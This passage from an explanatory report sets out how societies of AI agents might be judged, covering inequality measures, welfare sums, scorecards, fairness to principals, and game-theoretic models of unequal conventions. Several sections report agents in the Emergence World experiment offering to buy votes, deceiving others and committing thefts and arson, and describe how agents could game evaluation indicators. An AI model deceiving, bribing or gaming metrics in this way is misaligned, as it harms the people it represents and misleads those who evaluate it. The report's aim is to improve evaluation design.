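For the mixed world this is 1 − 0.3 × 0.41, or about 0.88, assuming that Akkil and colleagues used the standard formula and that the dead had nothing. The Claude and Gemini worlds stay at 0.48 and 0.51 because nobody died. The seemingly modest difference between the mixed world and the other two becomes very large.

Even without the correction, a Gini of 0.59 is close to the maximum for three agents, which is 0.67, compared with 0.9 for ten. With three survivors, a Gini of 0.59 means the richest held about nine tenths of the credits.

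Whether to count dead agents as zero or leave them out is a judgment. Counting them as zero makes sense if each agent worked for someone who now gets nothing. It makes less sense if the owner shut the agent down on purpose and moved its money elsewhere. But leaving dead agents out is a worse default, because a society's score can then improve when its poorest members die.

### Total or average?

Welfare raises the same problem, because the total and the average can rank outcomes differently when agents can create or delete one another, as in Emergence World. The table starts from society B, whose four agents get 25, 5, 5 and 5.

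| | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Society B | 40 | 10 |
| B after deleting the three poorest agents | 25 | 25 |
| B plus a fifth agent that gets 5, with no effect on the others | 45 | 9 |
| A different society of 100 agents that get 1 each | 100 | 1 |

Deleting the three poorest agents is a great improvement if we judge by the average, and adding one that harms nobody makes things worse. If we judge by the total, the best of the four societies is the one where a hundred agents get 1 each. Parfit called the extreme version of this the repugnant conclusion, which says that for any well-off population, a sufficiently large one whose members have lives barely worth living would be better. Programs are easy to copy, so an operator who reports total payoff could raise it just by running more copies.

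When the number of agents varies, the total also loses one of its advantages, because adding a constant to every payoff can change how it ranks outcomes. Suppose the designers give every agent 100 points for taking part. B's total rises to 440, but five agents that achieve nothing now total 500. Anyone who uses the total to decide how many agents there should be needs to know what a payoff of zero means, and nobody has settled that for most AI agents.

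One way to fix the average is to count every agent that ever existed, with whatever it received. Deleting the three poorest agents in B can then raise the average above 10 only if the survivor gains from the deletion. But adding a harmless fifth agent still lowers the average, so this fixes only the problem with deletion.

No world in the experiment gained a member. The survivors in the mixed world came closest. They approved a new agent called Lux, passed a protocol for welcoming it and published a letter to it, but Lux never appeared.

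Supporters of a scorecard would report the number of agents, the total and the average separately. A reader could then see that the average rose from 10 to 25 because three agents were gone.

### Ranking without a single score

An operator choosing between two designs needs to know which is better, and a scorecard may not provide an answer. One society is clearly better than another if it does at least as well on every indicator and better on at least one. By this test, no world in the first Emergence World table is clearly better than any other. Even the Claude world is not clearly better than the GPT-5-mini world, where every agent died, because the GPT-5-mini agents told no verified lies.

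When results come without a ranking, people tend to make their own. Angelo's article, for example, called Claude the safest in its headline and based its comparison largely on crime and survival. Companies could also choose the indicator that favors them. Anthropic could advertise the fewest crimes, Google the densest network of relationships and OpenAI the fewest lies.

A reasonable response is to set minimum standards before looking at the results. If an operator requires at least nine of ten agents to survive, only the Claude and Gemini worlds qualify, and a limit of one crime per agent per day then rules out the Gemini world. Nobody has to decide how many blog posts offset a crime, but someone does have to choose the standards, and a society that narrowly misses one fails however well it does on everything else. Still, it is easier to debate whether nine survivors in ten is the right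 standard than how many public posts offset a death.

### Merging the indicators

The other reply is to combine the indicators after all. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, do this for GovSim, a simulation in which LLM agents fish a shared lake for up to twelve months. They turn its five measures into one score, which comes to a maximum of 100 points with these weights:

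| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Months that the lake lasts | 25 |
| Share of runs that last all twelve months | 25 |
| Avoiding over-fishing | 25 |
| Total catch | 12.5 |
| Equality of the catch | 12.5 |

A group that never catches a fish gets full marks on the first three measures, so it scores at least 75. A second group starts with a full lake of 100 units and catches 50 a month, the most that can grow back in time. In the eleventh month it takes all 100 and the lake collapses. Its members share 600 of a possible 650 units equally, but the group scores at most 72 because no run lasts the full twelve months.

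Giving all five measures 20 points would reverse the order. The group that fished would get at least 74, and the one that caught nothing would get 60. (This assumes that an equal catch of nothing earns no points for equality. If it earns full points, the group with no fish leads by 87.5 to at most 72 under the unequal weights, and by 80 to at most 77 under equal weights.) A merged score therefore requires the choice of weights that separate indicators were supposed to avoid. It also rewards lasting twice, since the first two measures both concern how long the lake survives.

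The score also makes findings harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues told agents how they felt about one another, then compared groups of friendly agents with groups of hostile ones. For three GPT-4.1-mini agents, friendliness raised the score by 68 points. Lasting and restraint are together worth 75 points, so the increase alone doesn't show whether the friendly agents caught more fish.

In their defence, Shen and colleagues describe the score as oriented towards sustainability and publish the weights. Anyone with the five separate results can apply different weights and see whether the conclusion holds. Publishing the weights is a good rule for merged scores generally, but it only allows this check if researchers publish the separate results too.

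### Gaming the scorecard

People who build agents may also train them to raise the indicators without improving the society. Agents that did nothing for 900 steps and then stripped the orchard would score well on Perolat and colleagues' sustainability measure, because their average collection time would be about 950, even though they had left nothing behind. In Emergence World, three agents could get full marks for exploration by touring every building, and a vote to split one constitutional article into ten would look like legislative progress.

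The prompt urged agents to visit every landmark, post on the public billboard and propose new tools, so several indicators partly measure how well a model follows instructions. Akkil and colleagues anticipated that agents might write low-effort blog posts to raise their influence, so they had another language model reject such posts.

Defenders of using several indicators can reply that a single score is even easier to game, and that one indicator can reveal when another has been gamed. The agents that waited 900 steps would score well on sustainability but probably collect few apples, so their efficiency would be low. This protection fails if the indicators share a weakness. Places visited, tools used and public posts all rise with activity, so a busy but pointless society could score well on all three.

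It also helps to base indicators on records that the agents cannot alter. The Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed deals across all five worlds when they compared the offers with the voting and payment records. In the mixed world, the same kind of check confirmed 12 of 28 suspected deceptions. Some of the false alarms were agents truthfully reporting thefts and arson, so an operator who penalised every flagged agent would have taught them not to report crimes.

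## The case for judging by the people affected

The sums, inequality measures and scorecards discussed so far mostly take the agents' payoffs as given. But a payoff is a number that a designer chose, and it can rise while the person the agent represents gets little from it. Suppose a delivery firm's agent and a courier's agent bargain over how to split the $10 that each delivery earns. If the courier's agent gets one point for every deal it closes, it can score highly by accepting $1 a delivery all day, while the courier earns very little.

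A different approach is to judge a society of agents by the welfare of the people it affects, and by whether those people could accept its terms. The agents' payoffs then matter only as evidence about the people.

### Whose welfare counts

Someone has standing if their welfare counts in judging an outcome. Principals have the most obvious claim to standing, but people outside the system and the agents might also have it.

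Counting principals instead of agents changes the result whenever some people have more agents than others. Suppose a platform divides 100 hours of computing equally among ten agents, nine of which work for a firm and one for a courier. The Gini coefficient across the agents is 0. But the firm has 90 hours and the courier has 10, so the coefficient across the principals is 0.4, and the maximum for two principals is 0.5. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Virtual Agent Economies* that some agents represent individuals, some represent organisations and others may work independently, so a fair division among agents may not be fair to people.

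An equal share for every account would also give people a reason to create fake accounts. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest requiring proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human being. The system could establish this through a person's links to people it has already verified, or through an iris scan.

Counting outsiders can reverse a ranking of outcomes. Suppose delivery agents can use a main road, which is worth $10 to their principals, or a short cut through a quiet street, which is worth $12 to them but costs the residents $5 in noise and danger. The short cut is better for the principals, but the main road is better once the residents count, because the short cut's net value is only $7. No agent negotiates for the residents, and shoppers are in much the same position when software sets the prices they pay.

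Tennenholtz and Madmon describe a loan market in which the borrowers don't make the lending decisions either. They recommend judging such a market by whether different groups of borrowers end up equally well off, and they give a second reason why fair lenders may not achieve this, which is that the lenders may serve different pools of applicants. Suppose each of two lenders approves 70% of creditworthy applicants from either group, and their mistakes are independent. A creditworthy applicant who can apply to both has a 91% chance of getting at least one offer, compared with 70% for someone who can apply to only one. If one group lives mostly where only one lender operates, its members will do worse even though neither lender treats them differently.

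Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the agents themselves can be well or badly off. Some think welfare requires conscious experience and see no good reason to believe current AI systems have it. Others think the chance of experience is high enough to give agents' interests some weight, or that having goals could be enough without experience. No test exists that both sides accept. If agents did have moral standing, deleting one might be a harm in itself, and copying one would add another whose welfare counts.

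### What people could accept

People may fare tolerably well under terms they had no real chance to refuse. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, can reasonably be expected to endorse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, they must be able to endorse it freely, not because others dominate them, manipulate them or keep them uninformed. Rawls was writing about constitutions, so applying his principle to software agents is an analogy. The analogy is stronger for a platform whose rules people can hardly avoid than for a one-off sale.

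Philosophers who follow this approach disagree about how far to idealise the people whose acceptance matters, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* explains. An evaluator could look at what people actually accept, or at what they would accept with better information. The two are likely to differ greatly when agents act for people. A courier may have clicked "agree" once and never read any of the hundreds of deals that the agent then made. That click is weak evidence that the courier accepts the deals, but an evaluator can only guess what a well-informed courier would accept.

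### Stability for the right reasons

Whether people accept an arrangement also affects what happens to it when power shifts. Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, describes a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Prudent negotiators make it an "equilibrium point", so that neither state would gain by violating it. But each state remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change. Rawls calls such an arrangement a modus vivendi, in effect a truce. One of his examples is toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed that rulers should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either side would have abandoned toleration once it became dominant.

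In an overlapping consensus, by contrast, people with different religions and philosophies support the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. One person may support toleration because her faith requires it, and another because he values individual freedom. Rawls distinguishes such a consensus from a truce by considering whether people would still support the principles if their own side became stronger.

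Suppose, for example, that the firm and the courier would each get $2 from a delivery without a deal, and that bargaining gives each side this fallback plus half of what is left of the $10. Each then gets 2 + (10 − 2 − 2)/2, or $5. If the firm finds another way to make deliveries that raises its fallback to $4, it gets 4 + (10 − 4 − 2)/2, or $6, and the courier gets $4. A firm that had treated the even split as a truce would now demand $6, while one that supported it as fair would keep to $5, which is still more than its fallback.

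In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls wrote of "stability for the right reasons". The political theorist Shaun Young explains in *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* that Rawls thought people who live under just institutions should come to support them out of a desire to act justly. Rawls did not think the problem was to find sanctions that would make people comply with principles they reject.

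In Rawls's account, stability is part of justice instead of its rival, because the justice of the arrangement is what has to last. A 9-to-1 split that survives for a century because couriers are too weak to resist is not stable in this sense. Principles that people would not willingly uphold, even after living under them, are seriously defective as principles for that society. But an evaluator can't learn from this account which splits are just, or what is wrong with 9 to 1.

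Rawls's low opinion of truces can be challenged. Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, argues that a democracy differs from a treaty, and that self-interest can therefore support it even as power changes hands. Those who lose an election expect other chances to govern, and those who win expect to lose some day, so both have reasons to defend the rules even when the rules benefit their opponents. Nobody can overturn the rules alone, so each person's choice also depends on what they expect others to do.

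Suppose the party in power gets 6 a year and the other gets 4, and each is equally likely to govern in any later year. A governing party that breaks the rules gets 10 that year, but the conflict that follows leaves both parties with 2 a year. The party that breaks the rules therefore gains 4 once and loses an average of 3 in every later year. It will keep the rules if the chance of another year is always above 4/7, or about 57%, even if it doesn't care about justice.

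Basu's argument works because power rotates and the other party can retaliate. If one party became so strong that it could break the rules and get 10 every year, it would have no selfish reason to follow them. In a market for AI agents, a firm that can always afford the best model may never expect to be the weaker side, so the argument is less reassuring there than in a democracy with competitive elections.

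Young doubts that a moral consensus would do what Rawls wanted either. People may hold parts of their religion or philosophy more firmly than the shared principles, and a change in power could lead them to put those beliefs first. According to Basu, Rawls did think a truce could become a moral consensus if its institutions worked well for long enough, because people would learn to trust one another and compromise. A market that starts with selfish agents and enforceable rules might develop the same way, but only if the people behind the agents notice that others are following the rules.

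### Objecting, leaving and renegotiating

A software agent may follow a rule without supporting it in Rawls's sense, so that support has to come from its principal. How much an evaluator can infer from a lasting arrangement therefore depends on what the principals can do about it.

Suppose a courier can read the deals, understands them and could earn $4 a delivery on another platform. If she stays for years, the arrangement is probably worth at least $4 a delivery to her. If no other work is available, her staying shows only that the arrangement is better than nothing. If moving to the other platform would mean losing customer ratings worth $3 a delivery to her, she may stay for anything above $1.

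A right to renegotiate helps only if the other side has to respond. If a courier can ask for better terms but their agent accepts whatever the firm offers, the courier has no more influence than one who can't ask. Residents of the quiet street can't leave or renegotiate because they never had a contract. Their silence is not consent, and they need some other way to object, such as a complaint to the city.

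Even if everyone could leave freely, the arrangement might still depend on the balance of power between the parties. An operator could test this in a simulation by giving the firm's agent a more capable model. If that agent then pushes the split from 5–5 to 7–3, its earlier restraint did depend on that balance. If it keeps to 5–5, the operator would still need to find out whether the firm supports the even split or just hasn't updated the agent's instructions.

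### People who are used to a bad deal

Asking people whether they are satisfied can mislead, because people adjust their wishes to what they think they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If satisfied wants are all that matter, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes. Yet the fox thinks they are sour only because it can't have them, so its opinion can hardly justify keeping them out of reach. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences.

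The economist Amartya Sen raised the same problem about people in severe poverty. In *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns quotes his remark that someone hungry and homeless can rank high in happiness after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies".

This can mislead anyone who compares arrangements by survey. Suppose couriers in one market have always earned $1 a delivery and now earn $1.20, while couriers in another are used to $5 and now earn $4.50. If people judge their pay against what they are used to, the first group will report more satisfaction, although the second earns nearly four times as much. An approval vote has the same weakness, because people can approve of an outcome that exploits them. So 98% support for a town's proposals would not show that its terms were fair, even if the voters were people.

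Elster defines adaptive preferences by the unconscious process through which someone stops wanting what is out of reach. The philosopher Serene Khader counts a preference as adaptive only if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably not have formed in better ones. Someone who stops wanting a yacht because yachts are expensive might have an adaptive preference under Elster's definition but not under Khader's. Her definition is more useful for finding exploitation, but it requires a view of what basic flourishing involves.

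The evidence for such adaptation is real but limited. Robeyns describes work by Tania Burchardt on people in Britain born in 1970, which found that among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who chose to stay. But David Clark concluded from research on development that the evidence gives the adaptation argument only limited support.

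Outsiders can also wrongly conclude that people have adapted their preferences to their circumstances. Khader warns that they may mistake a lack of options for an adapted preference, overlook a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. A courier who takes $1 because the alternative is nothing may want $5 as much as anyone. Another may prefer low pay with flexible hours to higher pay without them.

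### Paternalism and the capability approach

Overriding what people report is therefore risky, and many object to it as paternalistic. Qizilbash observes in *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* that some theories deal with adaptation by setting stricter requirements for the desires that count, which makes it easier to justify policies that ignore what people actually want. The danger is greater when a platform profits from the decision, because an operator that cancels a courier's chosen terms "for her own good" may be replacing her judgement with its commercial interest.

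The capability approach, which Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, offers a middle way. It judges an arrangement by people's capabilities, which are what they have a real opportunity to do or be, as distinct from their functionings, which are what they actually do or become. Two couriers may each earn $1 a delivery, but if the first turned down $5 elsewhere because she likes her current hours and the second had no better offer, the first has a capability that the second lacks. An evaluator can object to the second courier's lack of options without telling the first how to live.

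This avoids only some of the paternalism. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that aiming at capabilities instead of functionings helps, as does treating choice as a central good. But she acknowledges that her idea of choice emphasises critical reasoning in a way that doesn't match how many people reason. Someone also has to decide which capabilities matter.

Robeyns shows that adaptation can affect this approach too. A group with low expectations that helps write the list of important capabilities may leave out things it considers unattainable. Someone may also pass up an opportunity because she believes it isn't meant for people like her. An evaluator who sees only that the opportunity exists will treat her decision as a free choice. For small projects, Robeyns recommends discussing such preferences with the people concerned. For large datasets, she suggests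 checking whether aspirations differ systematically by class, caste or gender.

By these ideas, an operator of an agent market would find out what principals can do before asking whether they are content. It could check whether couriers can read their agents' deals, cancel them, and move to another platform with their ratings intact. It could also survey couriers about their satisfaction, show them what similar couriers earn, and then survey them again. If satisfaction drops sharply, the first survey was poor evidence that they accepted the terms. If most still prefer their own arrangement, an outsider has less reason to object.

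### How open an agent economy is

Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, apply questions of fairness to whole economies of agents. A "sandbox economy", in their term, is a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. Such an economy may be intentional or may arise as people adopt agents. It is permeable to the extent that it and the human economy affect each other.

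Permeability affects how many people have a stake in the outcome. If agents cheat one another in a sealed simulation, nobody outside loses money, but in a permeable market the same behaviour defrauds real people. Tomašev and colleagues also warn of crashes that spread, citing the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. A separate currency for agents, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money, could reduce this risk. But a completely sealed economy would be useless to people, and no single company or government controls how open the economy becomes. Tomašev and colleagues expect the agent economy to become vast and highly permeable unless people act deliberately to prevent it.

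They also propose dividing shared resources, such as computing time, based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of an auction in which everyone starts with the same amount of money. The result should pass Dworkin's envy test, meaning nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits, and their agents bid for an urgent computing slot and access to a dataset. The slot sells for 70 and the dataset for 40. Ana gets the slot and keeps 30 credits, while Ben gets the dataset and keeps 60. Either could have afforded what the other has, so if both agents chose the best option their principals could afford, neither Ana nor Ben would want to swap. If Ana had started with 300 credits, she could have bought both items and had 190 left, and Ben would probably have envied her.

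Equal budgets do not guarantee this result if the agents differ in skill. If Ben needed the slot more but his agent misjudged the bidding and bought the dataset, he would envy Ana even though they had the same budget. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that an auction leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one. Taking account of those people would require another mechanism.

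A fair division may also reduce total welfare. The price of fairness is the gap between the highest attainable total and the total under the fair division. If two agents could get 9 and 1 but the fair division gives them 4 each, the gap is 2 out of 10.

### Unequal agents

The difference in skill between Ana's and Ben's agents is one instance of what Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) call agentic inequality in *Agentic Inequality*, which they revised in August 2026. They divide it into three parts:

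- **Availability** is whether someone can use an agent at all. A service may exist in a person's country but be too expensive, or not work in their language.
- **Quality** covers reasoning ability, speed, reliability, access to tools and temperament. An aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service.
- **Quantity** is how many agents someone can run. Several modest agents can sometimes outperform one better agent, especially if they differ from one another, but adding near-identical copies may bring little benefit.

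Sharp and colleagues argue that unequal access to AI agents differs from earlier gaps in access to technology. Running many agents is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool, and the agents can compete directly with one another. People with few alternatives may also depend more on their agents, so an outage or a mistake would hurt them more.

*Virtual Agent Economies* and *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) both cite early evidence that people with weaker agents get worse deals. Frequent trading could magnify the effect. An advantage of five cents on a single $10 deal is trivial, but over 10,000 deals it adds up to $500. If the winner spends that money on a better agent, the gap can widen.

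Agents could also reduce inequality. Sharp and colleagues mention agents that fill in forms and claim benefits for people who struggle with bureaucracy, and shopping agents that detect deceptive pricing. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* adds that agents could weaken online platforms' power over their users, and leaves open whether unequal agents are more troubling than existing inequalities.

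Sharp and colleagues discuss a proposal called universal basic agency. It treats access to an agent as what Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever their aims in life. Everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people had better ones or more of them.

Such a minimum would work well for some tasks and poorly for others. If a basic agent files a benefits claim correctly, its principal gets the full benefit no matter how good other people's agents are. But when a courier and a firm divide $10, the relative quality of their agents matters, and the courier's basic agent may achieve little if the firm upgrades its own. Some writers therefore suggest credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. This could help when a courier has many firms to choose from, but not when the only employer in town has a better agent.

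Sharp and colleagues do not settle what distribution of agents would be fair. They suggest measuring how agent use varies by income and region, how much better premium agents perform than free ones, and how agents of different ability fare against one another. They propose deciding which gaps are unacceptable through methods such as citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls. Adaptive preferences could distort the results of these methods too, because people who have only ever had weak agents may not expect anything better.

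## Do lasting arrangements tend to be good ones?

If bad arrangements reliably broke down, an evaluator would not have to choose between stability, welfare and fairness, because any arrangement that lasted would do well on all three. Agents that get little from an arrangement do have a motive to try something else, but this matters only if an agent can improve its position by acting alone. Copying success may also help, if agents copy members of groups that waste less, but they may instead copy agents that exploit the rest.

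### Dividing a pie

In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) had agents bargain, starting without any customs. Two agents at a time divide a pie, and each demands 30%, 50% or 70% of it. As in the earlier example of two agents dividing 10 units, both get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. The table gives one agent's payoff.

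| Own demand | Other demands 30 | Other demands 50 | Other demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The agents learn as follows:

1. In each period, agents meet in random pairs. On average, an agent bargains once per period.
2. An agent remembers what its last few opponents demanded, and assumes that the next one will demand 30, 50 or 70 in the same proportions.
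3. It makes the demand that would earn the most on average. If its last ten opponents made four demands of 30, three of 50 and three of 70, it expects 30 from demanding 30, 35 from demanding 50 and 28 from demanding 70, so it demands 50.
4. With a small probability, it picks a demand at random instead.

If everyone remembers only demands of 50, everyone demands 50, and each new meeting confirms what they expected. This outcome, which Axtell and colleagues call the equity norm, is fair and wastes nothing.

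Other histories lead to a "fractious" state. If an agent has met only demands of 30 and 70, 50 is never its best demand, because 50 succeeds only against opponents who ask for 30, and demanding 70 would earn more from them. Agents therefore alternate between aggressive demands of 70 and submissive demands of 30. Two aggressive agents get nothing, and two submissive ones leave 40% of the pie unclaimed. In one run, this state lasted for more than a billion periods.

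Axtell and colleagues put the average share in that run at about a quarter of the pie. The payoff table suggests a figure nearer 30%, because when three sevenths of the agents demand 30 and the rest demand 70, both groups average 30. Either figure is far below the 50 each agent would get by sharing equally. Without errors, that mix of demands is also a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that switched to 50 would average only about 21. The fractious state is a degenerate outcome that can outlast any practical planning period.

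### Classes that nobody designed

Axtell and colleagues then gave half the agents a dark tag and the other half a light one. The tags had no effect on ability, but agents could now remember dark and light opponents separately. Dealings between the two groups can then settle on an even split or on 70–30 in favour of either group. Without tags, an unequal split can't become a general rule because two agents have no shared way to tell which of them should get 70.

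In one run with fifty dark and fifty light agents, the population took 225 periods to reach a state where agents split evenly within their own group, but dark agents got 70 and light agents 30 when the two groups dealt with each other. Early chance events had led light agents to expect high demands from dark agents, so they asked for 30, and dark agents learned to keep asking for 70.

Under this discriminatory norm, dark agents average 60 and light agents 40 if agents meet their own type half the time and make no errors. The total is the same as under equal sharing, so anyone who judged the society by its persistence or total welfare would find no fault with it. In another run, the dark agents shared equally among themselves and took 70 when they met light agents, who were in a fractious state with one another. The light agents would average about 30 in that case.

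A discriminatory norm can be a Pareto improvement on a fractious state, in which the two groups are in constant conflict. Under the norm, a light agent gets 30 from a dark one, about what it would average in the fractious state, while the dark agent gets 70 instead of about 30. *The Evolution of Conflict over the Distribution of Gains from Cooperation* (Bowles and Chen, 2025) discusses a similar effect of property, where recognising who owns something may reduce fights over it. An unequal arrangement may therefore last partly because it reduced conflict, even though an equal one would have done so just as well.

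### How long is the long run?

Axtell and colleagues report that if agents have long memories and the population is much larger than the memory length, equal sharing within and between groups is the only stochastically stable state. This means that, in the long run, the population spends nearly all its time in that state as errors become rare.

The payoff table shows why equal sharing is hard to dislodge. An agent used to it has a reason to stop demanding 50 only if more than 40% of the opponents it remembers demanded 70, or an even larger share departed from 50 in other ways. In a fractious population, an agent can have a reason to start demanding 50 when only a little over 17% of the opponents it remembers did so, provided the others made a suitable mix of demands.

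The wait for equal sharing can still be very long, and it grows exponentially with memory length and the number of agents. With ten agents and an error rate of 10%, the move from a fractious state to equal sharing takes more than 100,000 periods on average if agents remember thirteen opponents, and around a million if they remember eighteen. The regime with a divided underclass lasts longer still. Even with ten agents of each type and a memory of ten, it broke down so rarely that Axtell and colleagues did not try to measure how long it lasts.

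Software agents can each have a million interactions, which people cannot. Agents that bargained once a second would complete a million periods in under twelve days, so the long run might fall within the time a planner considers. A billion periods would take about 32 years.

The model does not establish how often classes emerge. *New insights on the Emergence of Classes Model*, a 2011 replication by Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues, confirmed that waiting times grow with memory and population. But segregation never appeared with the original settings for the tagged agents (a population of 100 and a memory of twenty). It did appear with a population of twenty and a memory of five. It became much more common when agents replied to the single most frequent demand in memory instead of weighing all three. That rule also made a population without tags less likely to reach equal sharing first.

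Inequality is more likely in other models. *Inequity and Inequality in the Emergence of Conventions* (Cochran and O'Connor, 2019) concludes that unfair conventions are much more likely to emerge than fair ones in simple models of cultural evolution. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, O'Connor's book *The Origins of Unfairness* uses such models to explain why unfair conventions so often fall along lines of gender and race. In a lecture, O'Connor (2025) listed three preconditions for this: social categories, behaviour that depends on them, and learning. AI agents could meet all three if they learn from experience and can tell which company's model they are dealing with.

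Equal sharing may also lose its long-run advantage if agents understand the hierarchy they live in. In *Emergence in multi-agent systems, part II*, Dessalles, Galam and Phan (2006) gave agents an explicit representation of any dominant class that emerged, and class behaviour could then become stochastically stable. LLM agents can put such a hierarchy into words, so this variant may describe them better than the original model.

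### Who has to rebel

In the models so far, random errors end conventions. In *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) argue that people more often break a convention on purpose, because they would gain if others did the same, and that this changes which conventions last.

Suppose firms and couriers can deal on either of two sets of terms, and a firm and a courier who insist on different terms both get nothing.

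| Terms | Courier gets | Firm gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Equal | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Both sets of terms are equilibria. If the unequal terms are customary, firms will give them up once more than 6/11 of couriers, about 55%, insist on equality. If the equal terms are customary, couriers will give them up once more than 5/7 of firms, about 71%, insist on inequality. The equal terms would therefore last longer if the two groups were the same size and their members rebelled equally often.

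Now suppose there are 100 couriers and ten firms. The unequal terms end if at least 55 couriers rebel in the same period, while the equal terms end if at least eight firms do. If each courier and each firm has a 10% chance of rebelling in a given period, eight or more firms will rebel together about once in 2.7 million periods. The chance that 55 or more couriers will rebel together is below one in 10<sup>27</sup>. The unequal terms therefore last longer, although they are worse for the couriers and produce a smaller total.

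Random errors would have the opposite effect. Three firms offering equal terms by mistake would be enough to make couriers ask for equality, so equal terms would last longer even with 100 couriers. Hwang and colleagues find this historically implausible because it means the privileged group ends its own privileges by accident. They cite an experiment by Lim and Neary in which subjects departed from their best reply about 21% of the time when that reply led to the option they liked less, and about 2% of the time when it led to the one they preferred.

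Hwang and colleagues also find that an unequal convention can persist if members of the poorer group deal mostly with people nearby while the elite has wider networks. In the published version (2024), they apply this to wages and find that low pay set by powerful employers can persist despite resistance from individual workers.

*Persistent Institutions* (Bowles and Naidu, 2008) finds that if both classes are the same size and rebel at the same rate, the conventions that last are efficient and egalitarian. Barriers that keep people out of the upper class make unequal conventions more durable by keeping that class small.

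Bowles and Naidu use South Africa as their historical case. The real wages of black gold miners did not rise between 1910 and 1970, although productivity increased many times over. Strikes spread from the early 1970s and grew rapidly after the mid-1980s. Many employers then decided that the old terms were no longer profitable, and raised wages and promoted black workers before the political transition. Race relations that had lasted for a century collapsed in less than a decade. An observer in 1965 would have been wrong to take their persistence as a sign of consent.

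Software agents might make such rebellions rarer. In these models, a lower rate of rebellion has the same effect as a larger group. An agent that always accepts the best available offer never rebels, so a courier who relies on one does nothing to change the customary terms, however much she dislikes them.

### Punishment that stabilises anything

Deliberate punishment can sustain an arrangement that benefits nobody. Boyd and Richerson (1992) make this point in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*.

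Ten agents could have a rule that each must destroy one unit of its own money every round. Any agent that sees a violation must fine the violator 0.5, at a cost to itself of 0.1, and failing to impose a fine is also a violation. An agent that stopped destroying its money would save 1 but lose 4.5 in fines from the other nine. An agent that refused to punish a violator would save 0.1 but could lose more than 4 in fines. No agent gains by breaking the rule alone, so everyone complies and nobody has to pay for punishment, even though all ten would be better off without the rule.

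The same fines could stabilise contributions to the public good. Punishment makes an arrangement last whether or not it is good, so the survival of a rule enforced by punishment is very weak evidence that the rule is good.

However, punishing defectors is a public good, so cooperators can exploit punishers by leaving the work to them (Henrich and Boyd, 2001). If agents personally gain more from punishing than they lose, punishers may become more common at first, but Boyd and Richerson found that they remain a modest share of the population. The rule about destroying money avoids this problem because agents also punish those who don't punish. An operator who can fine agents automatically also avoids it, because no agent has to sacrifice anything to punish others. A marketplace's rules can therefore last as long as the operator enforces them, whether or not they benefit anyone else.

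### Extortion

One agent may also be able to impose an unequal arrangement without help. The folk theorem allows many possible outcomes in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found simple strategies that can force an unfair outcome on an opponent, which had been widely assumed to be impossible.

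An extortioner, in their sense, makes sure that its gain above 1 is always a fixed multiple of the other player's gain. For a multiple of three, it can choose its moves with these probabilities:

| What happened last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

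If the other player always cooperates, the extortioner ends up cooperating in seven rounds out of eleven. The other player then averages 3 × 7/11, or 1.91, while the extortioner averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11, or 3.73, which are gains of 0.91 and 2.73 above 1. If the other player always defects, both soon score 1 in every round. A player that cares only about its own score, and treats the extortioner's strategy as fixed, therefore does best by always cooperating.

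The arrangement is exploitative by this report's definition, since mutual cooperation would give both players 3. It is also slightly wasteful, with a total score of 5.64 instead of 6. With a multiple of five, the scores are 3.94 and 1.59. As the multiple grows, the other player's score approaches 1 and its reason to cooperate disappears, which limits how much the extortioner can demand.

Extortion depends on the extortioner refusing to change its strategy. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the extortioner could get 5 points a round by always defecting, so the two strategies are not in equilibrium. If the other player suspects that the extortioner might back down, it can refuse to cooperate until the terms improve, though this lowers both players' scores. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave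 both with nothing.

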